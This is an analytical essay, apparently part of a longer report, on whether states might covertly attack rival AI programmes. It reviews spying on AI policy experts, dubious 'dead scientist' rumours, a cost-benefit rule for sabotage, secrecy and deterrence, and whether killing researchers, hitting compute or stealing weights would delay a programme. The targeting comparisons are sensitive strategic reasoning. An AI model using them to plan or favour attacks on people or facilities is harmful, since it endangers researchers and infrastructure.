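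By early December the threat had not been carried out. Trump had told the news site Axios on 29 November that nobody should attack Iran again until Israel had a stable government. CNN, citing two American officials, had reported that US forces could begin major operations within 96 hours of an order.

### Spying on people who work on AI policy

Proofpoint, an American cybersecurity company, reported a different sort of case on 1 October 2026. It had watched a hacking group it calls TA419 impersonate American experts in AI and statecraft. The group wrote to other experts proposing joint projects, then tried to steal their email passwords. The Straits Times' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal e-mails from AI experts*, a Reuters report, says one of the people impersonated was a former senior official in the White House science office. The recent campaign targeted fewer than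 ten people in a handful of organisations. Proofpoint did not name the targets but said they included specialists in AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy.

Reuters found one of the recipients, a former White House official who now runs a university centre. He thought the invitation seemed slightly odd, asked around and realised that an impostor had sent it. He said he couldn't speculate about why anyone would want to hack him.

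Proofpoint attributes the campaign to China based on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets, which matched the known interests of Chinese intelligence. The Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied conducting espionage by hacking. The company's attribution is fairly careful. The title of its report describes the group as "China-aligned", a weaker claim than the news headline's "Chinese hackers", since a group can serve a government's interests without belonging to it.

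Malware and infrastructure can link an intrusion to earlier ones by the same people. The choice of targets is weaker evidence, because many governments would like to read the email of people who advise Washington on chip exports. Still, the group had been pursuing American and Japanese think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms since at least 2025, which narrows the list of suspects somewhat.

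The campaign was spying, or an attempt at it. The hackers wanted to read correspondence, so they needed it to continue, and Proofpoint did not report that they deleted, altered or broke anything. Their targets don't build AI systems, so even a destructive attack on them would not have slowed any laboratory. Proofpoint thought the targeting suggested an interest in American policymaking "rather than technology theft alone".

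A government preparing for sabotage would look for a way into a laboratory or a data centre rather than into policy advisers' mailboxes. China, if it was responsible, more likely wanted to know which restrictions on its AI industry were coming.

### Dead and missing scientists in the United States

Rumours about a secret campaign against American scientists spread on social media in the spring of 2026, after a retired air force general disappeared in February. The posts claimed that people with knowledge of nuclear weapons, space technology or unidentified flying objects were dying or vanishing one after another. The FBI and a House of Representatives committee began looking for connections, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, confirmed a formal inquiry in his department, as Ma (2026) reported in Fortune. James Comer, a Republican congressman, speculated that China, North Korea, Iran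 or Russia might be involved.

*Fact-checking claims about missing, dead scientists* (Tuquero, 2026), written for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, examines 14 cases from 2021 to 2026 and describes none of the people as an AI researcher. They did not all work together. The two who had worked at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, were an administrative assistant and a construction foreman. Others had studied comets, dark matter, rocket materials or anti-gravity, and one worked for the drug company Novartis.

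Police have identified a suspect in each of the two clearest killings. Nuno Loureiro, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was killed in December 2025 by a former schoolmate from Portugal, who also killed two students at Brown University and then shot himself. The Justice Department said the man had been planning the attack for at least six semesters, but it gave no motive. An astrophysicist who collaborated with NASA was shot dead at his home in February 2026. Police arrested a suspect, and the authorities believe he and the victim did not know each other.

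The FBI has said it has no evidence connecting the cases, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Says No Proof of Link in Cases of Missing And Dead*, and NASA has seen no national security threat in the cases that concern it. The inquiry was still open in August. That month New Mexico's medical investigator reported on the Los Alamos administrative assistant, whose body a hiker had found in a forest nearly a year after she went missing. She had died of a gunshot wound to the head, but the body was too decomposed to show whether someone else had fired, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inconclusive autopsy adds to mystery of Los Alamos lab worker found dead* (2026). Her family does not believe she killed herself. The case remains unsolved, and people who already suspect a plot will naturally read the finding as support.

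The list is a poor reason to suspect an attack. NASA, the air force, the weapons laboratories and the universities that work with them have employed a great many people, and over five years some of them will be murdered, kill themselves, have accidents or disappear. Anyone who collects those cases afterwards will have a frightening list. The people listed would also be strange targets for a state trying to slow a weapons programme. The missing general had left the air force almost 13 years earlier, and his wife thought it quite unlikely that anyone had taken him to extract "very dated secrets".

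The cases barely count as suspected state action. Iraq at least had a programme that Israel openly wanted to stop, and El-Meshad ran it. In the AI cases the suspicion came first, and politicians then proposed four different countries as the culprit.

### Killings with a possible link to AI

A few deaths have some connection to AI. During Russia's war with Ukraine, attackers have killed several Russian weapons designers, at least one of whom was reportedly working on AI for drones. Press reports, generally citing unnamed sources, point to Ukraine, but this is weaker evidence than an acknowledgement by the Ukrainian government.

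If Ukraine killed him, his work on AI still looks incidental, because a man who improves the drones fired at Ukrainian cities is a target whatever software he uses. He would have been in much the same danger if he had worked on better engines. To call his death an attack on AI research, one would need evidence that the killers chose him over equally important colleagues because of the AI. His case does show that working on AI doesn't protect someone who applies it to weapons in wartime, but it is weak evidence about the risk to people who train general-purpose models at a company.

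The young AI specialist who died in Iran in June 2025 is an even weaker case, since he was not on the Israeli army's list and may have died only because he lived near a target.

People acting without a state also attack AI figures. After an alleged arson attack on an AI executive's home in April 2026, prosecutors charged an individual. Governments do hire criminals to start fires, but such an attack need not involve a foreign service, since plenty of Americans dislike the AI industry for their own reasons. IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election research group, in which voters favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November 2026. When Rezaei threatened the Gulf sites that month, some social media users jokingly suggested data centres in their own towns instead.

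Almost none of these people would ever set fire to anything, but one of them could do so without any encouragement from abroad. Charging one person doesn't prove that he acted alone, because he could be a state's proxy. To implicate a government, investigators would need evidence linking the suspect to it, such as payments or messages from an intelligence officer. The victim's importance to the AI industry would not be enough, because it would also attract a lone arsonist.

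## When does a covert attack look worthwhile, and why hide it?

There is no proven attack on AI research to study, but governments have made similar choices about nuclear programmes, and the main things they have to weigh fit on one line. An attack looks worthwhile when

p × d × v > c + q × r

The left side is the benefit the attacking government expects: p is the chance that the operation succeeds, d is the number of months by which success would delay the rival, and v is what each month of delay is worth to the attacker. The right side is the expected loss. The term c includes the money and staff the operation needs and any agents or secret tools it uses up. The government adds to this q, the chance that others find out it was responsible, multiplied by r, the harm it would then suffer, including retaliation. v, c and r must be in the same unit. Leaders rarely put a dollar figure on such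 things, so the example below uses points.

### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering sabotaging a rival's laboratory. The numbers in this example are invented. Its advisers give the operation a 60% chance of success (p = 0.6) and expect success to delay the rival by three months (d = 3). Each month of delay is worth 10 points to the government (v = 10). The operation uses resources worth 2 points (c = 2) and has a 50% chance of being exposed (q = 0.5), which would do 40 points of damage to the government (r = 40). The expected benefit is 0.6 × 3 × 10 = 18 and the expected loss is 2 + 0.5 × 40 = 22, so the government should not go ahead.

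Then its leaders hear a more frightening briefing about what the rival could do with its AI, and they raise v to 15. The benefit becomes 27 and the cost is still 22, so the same operation now looks worthwhile, even though the rival has done nothing new and the operation is no more likely to succeed. The benefit exceeds the cost once v passes about 12.2. Exaggerated fear of a rival is therefore dangerous in itself, because overestimating the value of delay by less than a quarter is enough to produce an attack. If 10 was the right figure all along, the leaders think they are gaining 5 points on average when they are really losing 4.

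Several smaller mistakes can together do the same harm, because the terms on the left multiply. If the advisers overstate p, d and v by a fifth each, the benefit rises from 18 to about 31, though no single estimate would look unreasonable. Overconfidence about secrecy can also make an attack look worthwhile. With v back at 10, this happens once the planners believe the chance of exposure is below 40%.

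History gives some reason to doubt that p is high. A book review from the Modern War Institute at West Point cites a count of 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments between 1947 and 1989, of which fewer than 40% installed a new regime. Overthrowing a government differs from spoiling an experiment, so this figure can't simply be used as p, but the officials who approved those operations presumably expected a higher success rate.

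### Fear and the value of delay

The hardest number to estimate is probably v, since it depends on forecasts of a technology that doesn't exist yet and on what a foreign government would do with it.

Burdette and Demelash developed a framework for preventive attack, which they kept in the later version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Its four variables, as quoted in the AI research newsletter Import AI, largely match the rule: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of preventive strategies, the costs of those strategies, and whether leaders see conflict with the rival as inevitable. The rule has no letter for inevitability, but inevitability affects several of its terms. A leader who is sure that war is coming will expect to suffer the rival's blows anyway, so r shrinks, and every month that keeps the rival weak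 becomes more valuable.

Burdette and Demelash find the odds of attack highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. They consider war unlikely, but think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Under the rule, one reason could be that a state that already has AGI may expect it to make an attack easier and retaliation less painful, though Burdette and Demelash may have had a different reason in mind. Their low estimate of the probability of war doesn't carry over to secret sabotage, which takes less to try.

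Import AI concluded from this that if leaders who believe in powerful AI are more likely to attack, experts who explain to governments how much AI could change may be making war more likely. Yet hardly anyone would recommend keeping governments uninformed. The problem is smaller if the most dramatic forecasts are wrong. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military advantage of having AGI first is uncertain and easy to overstate, because armies adapt to their enemies and AGI on the battlefield would run into many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to hide and hurry their projects. They might still fear economic and technological subjugation, which Michael Mazarr describes alongside military defeat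 in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

The value of delay also depends on what the rival intends. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game between two states. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough to let it override State B's sovereignty. Only A knows whether it would do so. A sends a signal of its restraint, and B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive conflict. If B holds back, A gets its advantage.

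In the rule, B's v is an average over the two kinds of rival A might be, weighted by how likely B thinks each is. Delaying an aggressive rival is worth a great deal, and delaying a restrained one much less. A restrained A therefore has a strong reason to prove its restraint. But an aggressive A would also like to look restrained, so promises alone shouldn't change B's beliefs much. A convincing signal has to be one that an aggressive state would lose too much by sending.

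### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that leaders judge the numbers correctly and that a government acts like one person adding up the country's interests. In practice, the people who estimate p and d often work for the agency that would carry out the operation. They have spent years preparing it, and success would bring them money and influence, so they may guess too high even if they are sincere. Official American estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran were well above anything outside analysts could find in the inspectors' figures.

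Politicians also have interests of their own. Duffield (2024), in *A narrative approach to analysis of covert action*, challenges accounts that, like the rule, start from risk. He argues that covert action serves stories about threats, particularly those that matter to the audiences that keep a government in power. If he is right, a leader might order sabotage because supporters expect action, whatever result the rule gives. Exposure could even help the leader. The exposure of the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, harmed the United States but helped President Kennedy for a while. According to Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, he was astounded when his approval rating rose to 82% afterwards. They attribute the rise to his looking like a man of action, although voters also tend to rally round a president in a crisis.

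Some operations never reach the person who should weigh them. Cormac and Aldrich note that some scholars apply "plausible deniability" inside a government, where it lets senior officials deny knowledge and blame subordinates. This gives the subordinates a reason not to ask for approval. In the Iran–Contra affair, members of President Reagan's National Security Council staff used money from secret arms sales to Iran to support rebels in Nicaragua. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, told Congress in 1987 that he had kept this use of the money from Reagan so that the president could deny it. An agency that acts like this may hardly consider r, since the whole country bears it. The victim can't easily tell a rogue operation from an authorised one and may retaliate as though the leaders had ordered it.

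The rule also covers only one attack. A victim that discovers sabotage will improve its defences, so a second attempt is less likely to work. If p falls from 0.6 to 0.4 in the invented example, the benefit at v = 15 falls from 27 to 18, and the attack is no longer worthwhile even to frightened leaders. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how states might handle advanced AI, lists as open questions whether repeated sabotage is viable and whether world leaders would pursue it. A government that expects only one good chance has a reason to save it for when delay matters most. But new defences can also slow the victim down, because engineers who have to check every component and clear every visitor get less done. Estimates of d would not include this delay.

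A state that attacks foreign researchers also sets a precedent that makes it easier for others to justify attacking its own. In principle this belongs in r, but planners can easily forget it, because the consequences may come years later and from a different country. It should worry the countries with the most prominent AI researchers. Iran presented its threat against technology companies in the Gulf as a reply to assassinations at home.

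### Who is the secrecy for?

Secrecy lowers q, but it is less clear whom it deceives. *Secret Wars*, Carson's 2018 book about outside powers that secretly join foreign wars, found that other major powers almost always detect their involvement. If the rival knows anyway, secrecy must serve another purpose, and scholars disagree about what that is.

Austin Carson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thinks secrecy keeps wars small. His best example is the Korean War. American intelligence concluded in late 1951 and early 1952 that Soviet pilots were fighting American and allied aircraft over North Korea. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying combat missions every day, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of Carson's book. The Soviet Union hid its role, and the United States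 also kept it secret for decades, though it could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing the evidence.

Carson argues that both governments kept quiet because they feared a larger war. An announcement would have given American hawks a reason to demand attacks on the Soviet Union, and Moscow might have read it as a sign that Washington no longer cared about keeping the war limited. By staying quiet, each side showed the other that it wanted to keep the war limited. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls this "tacit collusion". He borrows from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. In Carson's account, the rivals fight backstage, where they can see each other, and keep up the appearance of a limited war in front of the public.

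In an interview, E-International Relations' *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson said that his book is about sustained campaigns in wars that could plausibly spread, and that other considerations often drive secrecy in peacetime covert action and isolated raids. A peacetime attack on an AI laboratory would therefore be outside the cases he studied. His reasoning may still apply if the two countries could destroy each other, since their leaders would have the same motive to keep angry voters out of the dispute. He also mentioned a drawback, that a government confident of its rival's silence may be more willing to intervene. That confidence lowers r in the rule.

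In *The United Nations and the Accidental Rise of Covert Intervention*, Michael Poznansky (2020) argues that the United Nations Charter's ban on force rarely stopped the United States from intervening but often led it to hide what it did. Article 2(4) of the Charter, signed in June 1945, forbids force against another state's territory or political independence. Poznansky counts three open American attempts at regime change in Latin America during the Cold War and 18 covert ones. Open violations would have made American treaty promises look worthless and American moral claims hypocritical. Leaders acted openly when they could find a legal excuse, such as self-defence or the approval of an international body.

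His main case is the Bay of Pigs. In February 1960 Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, wrote that the United States could seize Cuba by direct military action, but that this would prove it was unwilling to abide by its treaties when they conflicted with its interests. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to Kennedy, later argued that admitting involvement meant admitting a breach of the UN Charter. So the CIA trained Cuban exiles to invade instead. Kennedy also cut back the air strikes meant to support them, partly to hide the American role. Secrecy made the invasion less likely to succeed without making exposure less likely, since American newspapers had reported on the training camps before the landing.

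The memos support Poznansky's argument better than the intervention counts do. He cites an estimate that the United States intervened militarily in the region at least 35 times between the Spanish-American War of 1898 and the mid-1930s, and contrasts this with the few open interventions after 1945. But Franklin Roosevelt had renounced such interventions in the 1930s, so the change began about ten years before the Charter. In their memos, Burke and Schlesinger were advising in private and had little reason to invent legal worries, though Burke also listed other risks.

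Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich, who study the history of intelligence, doubt that deniability was ever very plausible. They think a government can leave an operation unacknowledged even when it is visible, and that the lack of an admission matters more than secrecy. British officials had already seen this in 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody was likely to suspect Britain and nobody could prove its part, and "deniable" if people probably would suspect Britain, perhaps with evidence, but ministers could still get away with denying it in Parliament or at the United Nations.

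Britain's secret war in Yemen was deniable in this sense. In the mid-1960s Britain backed opponents of the Egyptian forces there. President Nasser knew so much about the operation that he sent the people running it a Christmas card, but Egypt and Britain did not go to war over it. Cormac and Aldrich think that open secrecy of this kind lets a state show that it is serious while sparing both governments the public confrontation that an admission would bring. They also cite February 2018, when dozens of Russians died fighting American-backed forces in Syria and a refusal to acknowledge what had happened helped to defuse the crisis.

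They also warn that if governments routinely carry out operations that everyone suspects but nobody admits to, people start to see foreign plots everywhere and the operations have more unintended consequences. In the long run this could raise tension and make conflict more likely.

Israel's open claim to have killed Iranian scientists in June 2025 doesn't settle which theory is best. Carson could point out that Israel was already openly bombing Iran and had little left to hide, while Poznansky could point out that Israel described its attack as pre-emptive and so had a legal argument. The motives can coexist, and a government planning to sabotage an AI laboratory in peacetime would probably fear both escalation and legal embarrassment.

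### Why secrecy and deterrence conflict

The only benefit of an attack considered so far is delay. A government may also want to deter the rival from trying again, or to warn others who are thinking of starting. That requires the rival to know that someone attacked it and, at least roughly, who and why. Cormac and Aldrich write that covert action communicates something only if the target can "both see and understand it". When British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the 1960s, communication inside the Indonesian army was so poor that the raids didn't have the intended deterrent effect.

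Sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault fails this condition completely. If fast16 had any victims, they could hardly have given up a weapons programme in response to a threat they hadn't noticed. A government that blames its own engineers might cancel the project, which would help the attacker. But it might also hire better engineers, and the attacker can't tell it what would make the trouble stop.

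The secrecy that keeps q low therefore removes any deterrent benefit. A government that wants delay should hide the attack, but one that wants to deter has to let the target know who did it and accept more risk of retaliation. A specific demand also helps identify the attacker, because only a few governments would want a particular model's training stopped.

Open secrecy is an attempt to send other countries a message through an attack without officially admitting to it. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria, which it did not officially admit until 2018. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on work by Carson and Keren Yarhi-Milo, write that the strike was meant to show resolve to other countries seeking nuclear weapons, namely Iran, and that this depended on nobody believing Israel's denials. Iran evidently understood the message but kept adding centrifuges at Natanz for years.

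Secrecy also weakens the threat of retaliation that might deter an attacker. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces several possible attackers and sees only an unreliable signal of whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The defender wants to punish only the guilty, but it can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker or react to an attack that never took place. If one possible attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others have less to fear and become more aggressive too. Better attribution doesn't always improve deterrence in the model.

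False alarms could be a particular problem for AI. A laboratory that has been sabotaged may suspect sabotage whenever a training run fails, although runs also fail for ordinary reasons. Its government could then punish a rival that had done nothing.

### When the victim is a company

The collusion Carson describes worked in Korea because the two governments controlled the evidence. Governments also keep each other's secrets outside wars. In the 2019 interview he described research with Allison Carnegie showing that the United States has sometimes withheld intelligence about other countries' nuclear programmes, including Israel's, for fear that publicity would encourage more countries to seek the bomb. An AI company has no such diplomatic reason for silence. If someone attacks its data centre or corrupts its models, customers notice the outage, staff talk, and the company's own government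 may learn of it from the news.

Governments may struggle to keep an attack on a company quiet. Since 2023, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose a cyberattack that matters to investors within four business days of deciding that it does, unless the attorney general asks for a delay on security grounds. They don't have to say who did it, but their insurers may have a reason to find out, because many policies exclude acts of war. In 2017, malware called NotPetya wiped computers at the drug company Merck. The American and British governments attributed it to Russia, which denied launching it. Merck's insurers refused to pay on the grounds that this was a warlike act, and the companies argued about it publicly in the New Jersey courts until an appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023.

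Outsiders can go further and name suspects. Winter-Levy criticises Carson for saying little about satellite images, smartphones and private investigators, and points to Bellingcat, a group of online researchers that apparently identified the Russian agents who travelled to Britain to poison the former spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. Russia denies responsibility. British officials reportedly learned of several of Bellingcat's findings shortly before the public did. According to an October 2025 essay from E-International Relations, such work has strengthened NATO's collective response to Russia, but Russia has adapted by carrying out identifiable operations and not acknowledging them.

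All this raises q, but by less than it first seems. A company can usually identify what broke but not which government was responsible. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because admitting that an intruder altered a product is bad for business.

This could raise or lower r. Once the attack is public, the victim's government can no longer ignore it, and voters may push for a harsher response than leaders would have chosen. But leaders may also see damage to a private business as less of an affront than damage to a state laboratory, and settle for expelling some diplomats. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Sabotage as a New Normal* reports that European governments have expelled dozens of Russian intelligence officers. One count it cites found only four cases of actual or attempted Russian sabotage in the first half of 2025, a steep fall. The article warns that it is difficult to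 prove the Western response caused the fall, and some of the expulsions happened before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, well before the fall began.

In the invented example, publicity might raise q from 0.5 to 0.8. With r still at 40, the expected cost rises from 22 to 34, and even leaders who value a month's delay at 15 points should hold back. But if they also expect no one to retaliate very hard for an attack on a company, and so lower r to 25, the cost falls back to 22, the same as for a state laboratory, and the frightened leaders attack.

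## Would losing researchers slow an AI programme?

A government weighing an attack on a rival's researchers has to estimate d, the number of months the attack would delay the rival. That depends on how hard the researchers are to replace. Some strategists think AI researchers are nearly irreplaceable. Economists have measured the effects of sudden losses of researchers in other sciences, and their results suggest that the people closest to the loss suffer for years while the wider field can recover.

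### The case that people are the weak point

Rehman thinks the management of talent will be "far more consequential" in the race to AGI than chips, export controls or models, though he accepts that those will matter too. He bases this on the nuclear age, when governments hunted Heisenberg and Fakhrizadeh, and competed for German engineers after the Second World War, because they believed that a few gifted people have an outsized effect on technology. He expects governments to come to see leading AI scientists the same way, and so to stop treating them as off limits.

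One of his examples is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket specialist at the California Institute of Technology who worked for the American military during the Second World War. He was falsely accused of espionage during the postwar anti-communist panic, and the United States expelled him in 1955. He went on to found China's missile and space programmes. The case is good evidence that one expert can matter a great deal to a country that has few. It is weaker evidence that losing one does much harm to a country that has many, since the United States landed astronauts on the Moon 14 years later without him.

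Frazier bases his argument mainly on what companies will pay for researchers. He cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He also cites research on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised its American competitors. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, found that about 200 researchers led DeepSeek's progress and that about a quarter of them had spent time at American academic institutions. Frazier infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by monitoring those 50 or so people and making it harder for them to go home.

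Frazier says he isn't endorsing that tactic, calls the $100 million figure "somewhat unbelievable" and concedes that many AI companies may be overvalued. Rehman thinks a desperate rival might abduct or harm American researchers, but he finds the ethics murky and thinks the United States should consider such methods only "reluctantly".

The pay offers are poor evidence that researchers are irreplaceable, because they reflect what a researcher is worth to one company competing with another. A company might sensibly pay a fortune for someone who helps it catch up a few months sooner, or to keep that person away from a competitor, even if losing them would barely slow the field as a whole. The offers also suggest that laboratories can lose valued people to each other and keep working.

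DeepSeek's success can support either answer. A team of 200 is small enough to seem vulnerable to losing people. But about 150 of the 200 had never spent time at an American university, and if such a team could do so well so quickly, much of the necessary knowledge must already have been widely available.

### What happened when science lost people

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of losing scientists and losing laboratories in Germany. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from the universities, and Allied bombers later destroyed university buildings. Officials dismissed people for their ancestry or politics, and the bombers were attacking cities, so neither loss depended much on how well a department was already doing.

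A 10% loss of human capital (scientists and their skills) reduced output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, enough to move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile if output followed a bell curve. A 10% loss of physical capital (buildings and equipment) reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. The loss of scientists still had an effect in the long run, while the effect of the bombing faded. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially damaging.

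This is the best evidence for Rehman's view, but it has limits. The laboratories of the 1930s used far less expensive equipment than modern AI research does. Many of the dismissed scientists also went abroad and kept working, so American departments could gain from German losses. And a tenth of a group the size of DeepSeek's would be 20 people, nearly twice as many as the eleven on the Israeli army's list of scientists killed in June 2025, whom Israel killed in an open war.

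Research on early deaths gives a better idea of what happens after the loss of one important person. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 leading American life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 5,267 coauthors of these scientists with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthors had lived. After a death, the coauthors' output of papers, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5 to 8% on average, with no sign of recovery.

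The fall became statistically significant only three to four years after the death. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors take time to use up the scientist's last ideas, and may not feel the absence until they apply for a new grant. Close collaborators did not do clearly worse than occasional ones, so losing a particular set of skills from a team explains only part of the effect. The fall was larger for coauthors who worked on similar topics to the dead scientist, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas.

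A team that permanently loses 8% of its speed needs about 13 months to do 12 months of work, so it falls behind by roughly a month a year. At that rate, it would take about three years to lose the three months assumed in the previous section's invented example. A government that believes the race for AGI will be over in two or three years would gain little from such a modest delay.

The 2008 study followed people who had worked with the dead scientists, so it could not show what happened to the scientists' fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, some suddenly and some after a long illness. They used an algorithm that groups papers by topic to identify 3,076 small subfields where these scientists had been working. They then compared the change in publication in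 those subfields with the change in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had lived, so that trends affecting both groups would cancel out.

The number of papers by the dead scientists' collaborators fell by 20.7%, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so after five years the rise had fully made up for the fall. There was an even larger rise, of about 38%, in the number of papers by non-collaborators that ended up among the 1% most cited in their year.

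Most of the scientists behind this growth had done little or no work in the subfield while the leading scientist was alive. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. They also found signs that fewer outsiders entered the subfield when the scientist's collaborators formed a close-knit group or could influence who got funded and published.

### Does this apply to a company?

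Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences that are organised differently. Their example is "big science", such as particle physics, where equipment is so expensive that a few enormous teams make up the whole field. Training the largest AI models looks more like particle physics than like a small subfield of biology.

The difference could make a loss either more or less harmful. A company can reassign people the next morning, and its engineers share code and records, unlike a professor's scattered coauthors. But only about 12% of the coauthors in the 2008 study worked in the same place as the scientist who died, and on average more than nine years had passed since their last joint paper. An AI team that lost someone mid-project would probably feel it within weeks. Outsiders can't simply take over the work, because they lack the computers.

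The studies of early deaths mostly concern the loss of one person at a time, but an attacker might kill or frighten off several members of one team. This happened in Iran, but nobody has been able to measure the delay it caused. The most likely result for an AI company seems to be a sharper disruption than the economists found, followed by a faster recovery, but no study has tested this.

### How quickly competitors could fill the gap

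If one laboratory lost researchers, it might fall behind its competitors without AI progress as a whole slowing much. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, estimates in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that about five companies are in the race, or a dozen at most, with perhaps only two at the front. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. By early June Ferguson thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 might already have matched it.

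Ideas spread between AI companies because researchers publish some of their methods and take their experience with them when they change employers, even if the law stops them from taking documents. Much of what a dead researcher knew may therefore already be known at two or three other companies.

Some developers also release their model weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. According to Ferguson, Anthropic thought that open models and foreign developers would match Mythos within six to 18 months. On either estimate, if an attack stopped the leading company altogether, its competitors and the open models would not be very far behind the point it had reached.

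The gap may understate the delay, though, because followers partly depend on leaders. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of distillation, training a model on the answers of a better one. If that is common, the four months partly measure how fast the followers can copy. Without a leader to learn from, they would have to find the next step themselves, which could take much longer.

### Research done by AI systems

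AI systems now do some of the work that an attacker would hope to stop by removing researchers. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) says that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

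The companies produced these figures themselves, and both benefit from looking advanced. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. The share of code also leaves out other parts of research, such as deciding what to build and checking whether it works. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and Help Net Security reported in September that more than half of the longer tasks its agents completed had needed human intervention.

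AI agents did less well in one outside test. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

If the companies' figures are even roughly right, a laboratory that lost some programmers could replace much of their work with more computing, but it would find it harder to replace the people who choose the research questions and recognise bad results. Automation probably makes most employees less critical to a programme, though it may make a few more critical.

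### People, compute and weights

Once AI systems do part of the research, an attack on a laboratory's compute removes the labour those systems provide as well as equipment, and it affects every project at once. That makes compute a more attractive target than people for a government that wants delay.

Compute also seems scarcer than researchers at present. Ferguson lists nine constraints on the AI race, four of which are computing power, advanced chip factories, the machines those factories need, and electricity. Another covers both elite engineers and data scientists, whom he numbers "in the hundreds", and the electricians and builders who construct data centres. He attributes China's lag mainly to computing, since the United States invests far more in it and China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

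Rehman's own figures are some evidence against his conclusion that talent matters far more than chips. He writes that Chinese universities train about half of the world's top AI researchers and American ones about 18%. If he were right, China should be ahead. The comparison is rough, because many researchers who trained in China have worked in the United States, though Rehman says more of them now stay in China.

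The German evidence seems to contradict this, because departments recovered from bombing but not from the loss of their scientists. But a modern AI laboratory depends on its machines far more than a physics department did in the 1930s, and few suppliers could replace them, since factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced chips. An attacker in a race also cares more about the next few months than the next few decades, so even temporary damage could be worth causing. However, large companies spread their compute over many sites, which makes it a weaker target. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, Amazon moved the work elsewhere.

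A government that fears falling behind more than it fears the technology has reason to steal a model's weights rather than attack researchers. It would get the result of hundreds of people's work without having to recruit any of them. If the model can do research, a government with enough chips to run it could also use it to do some of the laboratory researchers' work. But theft doesn't slow the victim, and destroying the weights would cause only a short delay if the owner had a spare copy.

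Killing researchers is also likely to provoke more anger than damaging machines or copying files. In the previous section's terms, r is higher for an attack on people, and d is probably lower.

Several changes could reverse this. One laboratory might get far ahead with an unpublished method that only a few people understood, which is roughly what the Allies feared about Heisenberg. A government could create that situation by merging its AI companies into a single secret project. Chips could become so plentiful that owners could replace them within weeks. Progress could also come to depend more on new ideas than on bigger computers. Ferguson's first constraint is that large language models may lose their capacity to keep learning. If he is right, someone will have to invent a way around it.

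A government could also overestimate how much depends on one researcher. Groves and his advisers did so with Heisenberg, and officials who have read about $100 million signing bonuses may do so with an AI researcher.

### Fear as a separate channel

An attack can also slow a programme by scaring the researchers it doesn't harm. Frazier imagines that after a successful attack on a handful of AI experts, others might hesitate to go to work, leave the field, or move to a country that takes their safety more seriously. This scenario is hypothetical, but the German engineers in Egypt reacted in a similar way. AI researchers could leave more easily than most, because employers in several countries compete for them and the best paid could afford to stop working.

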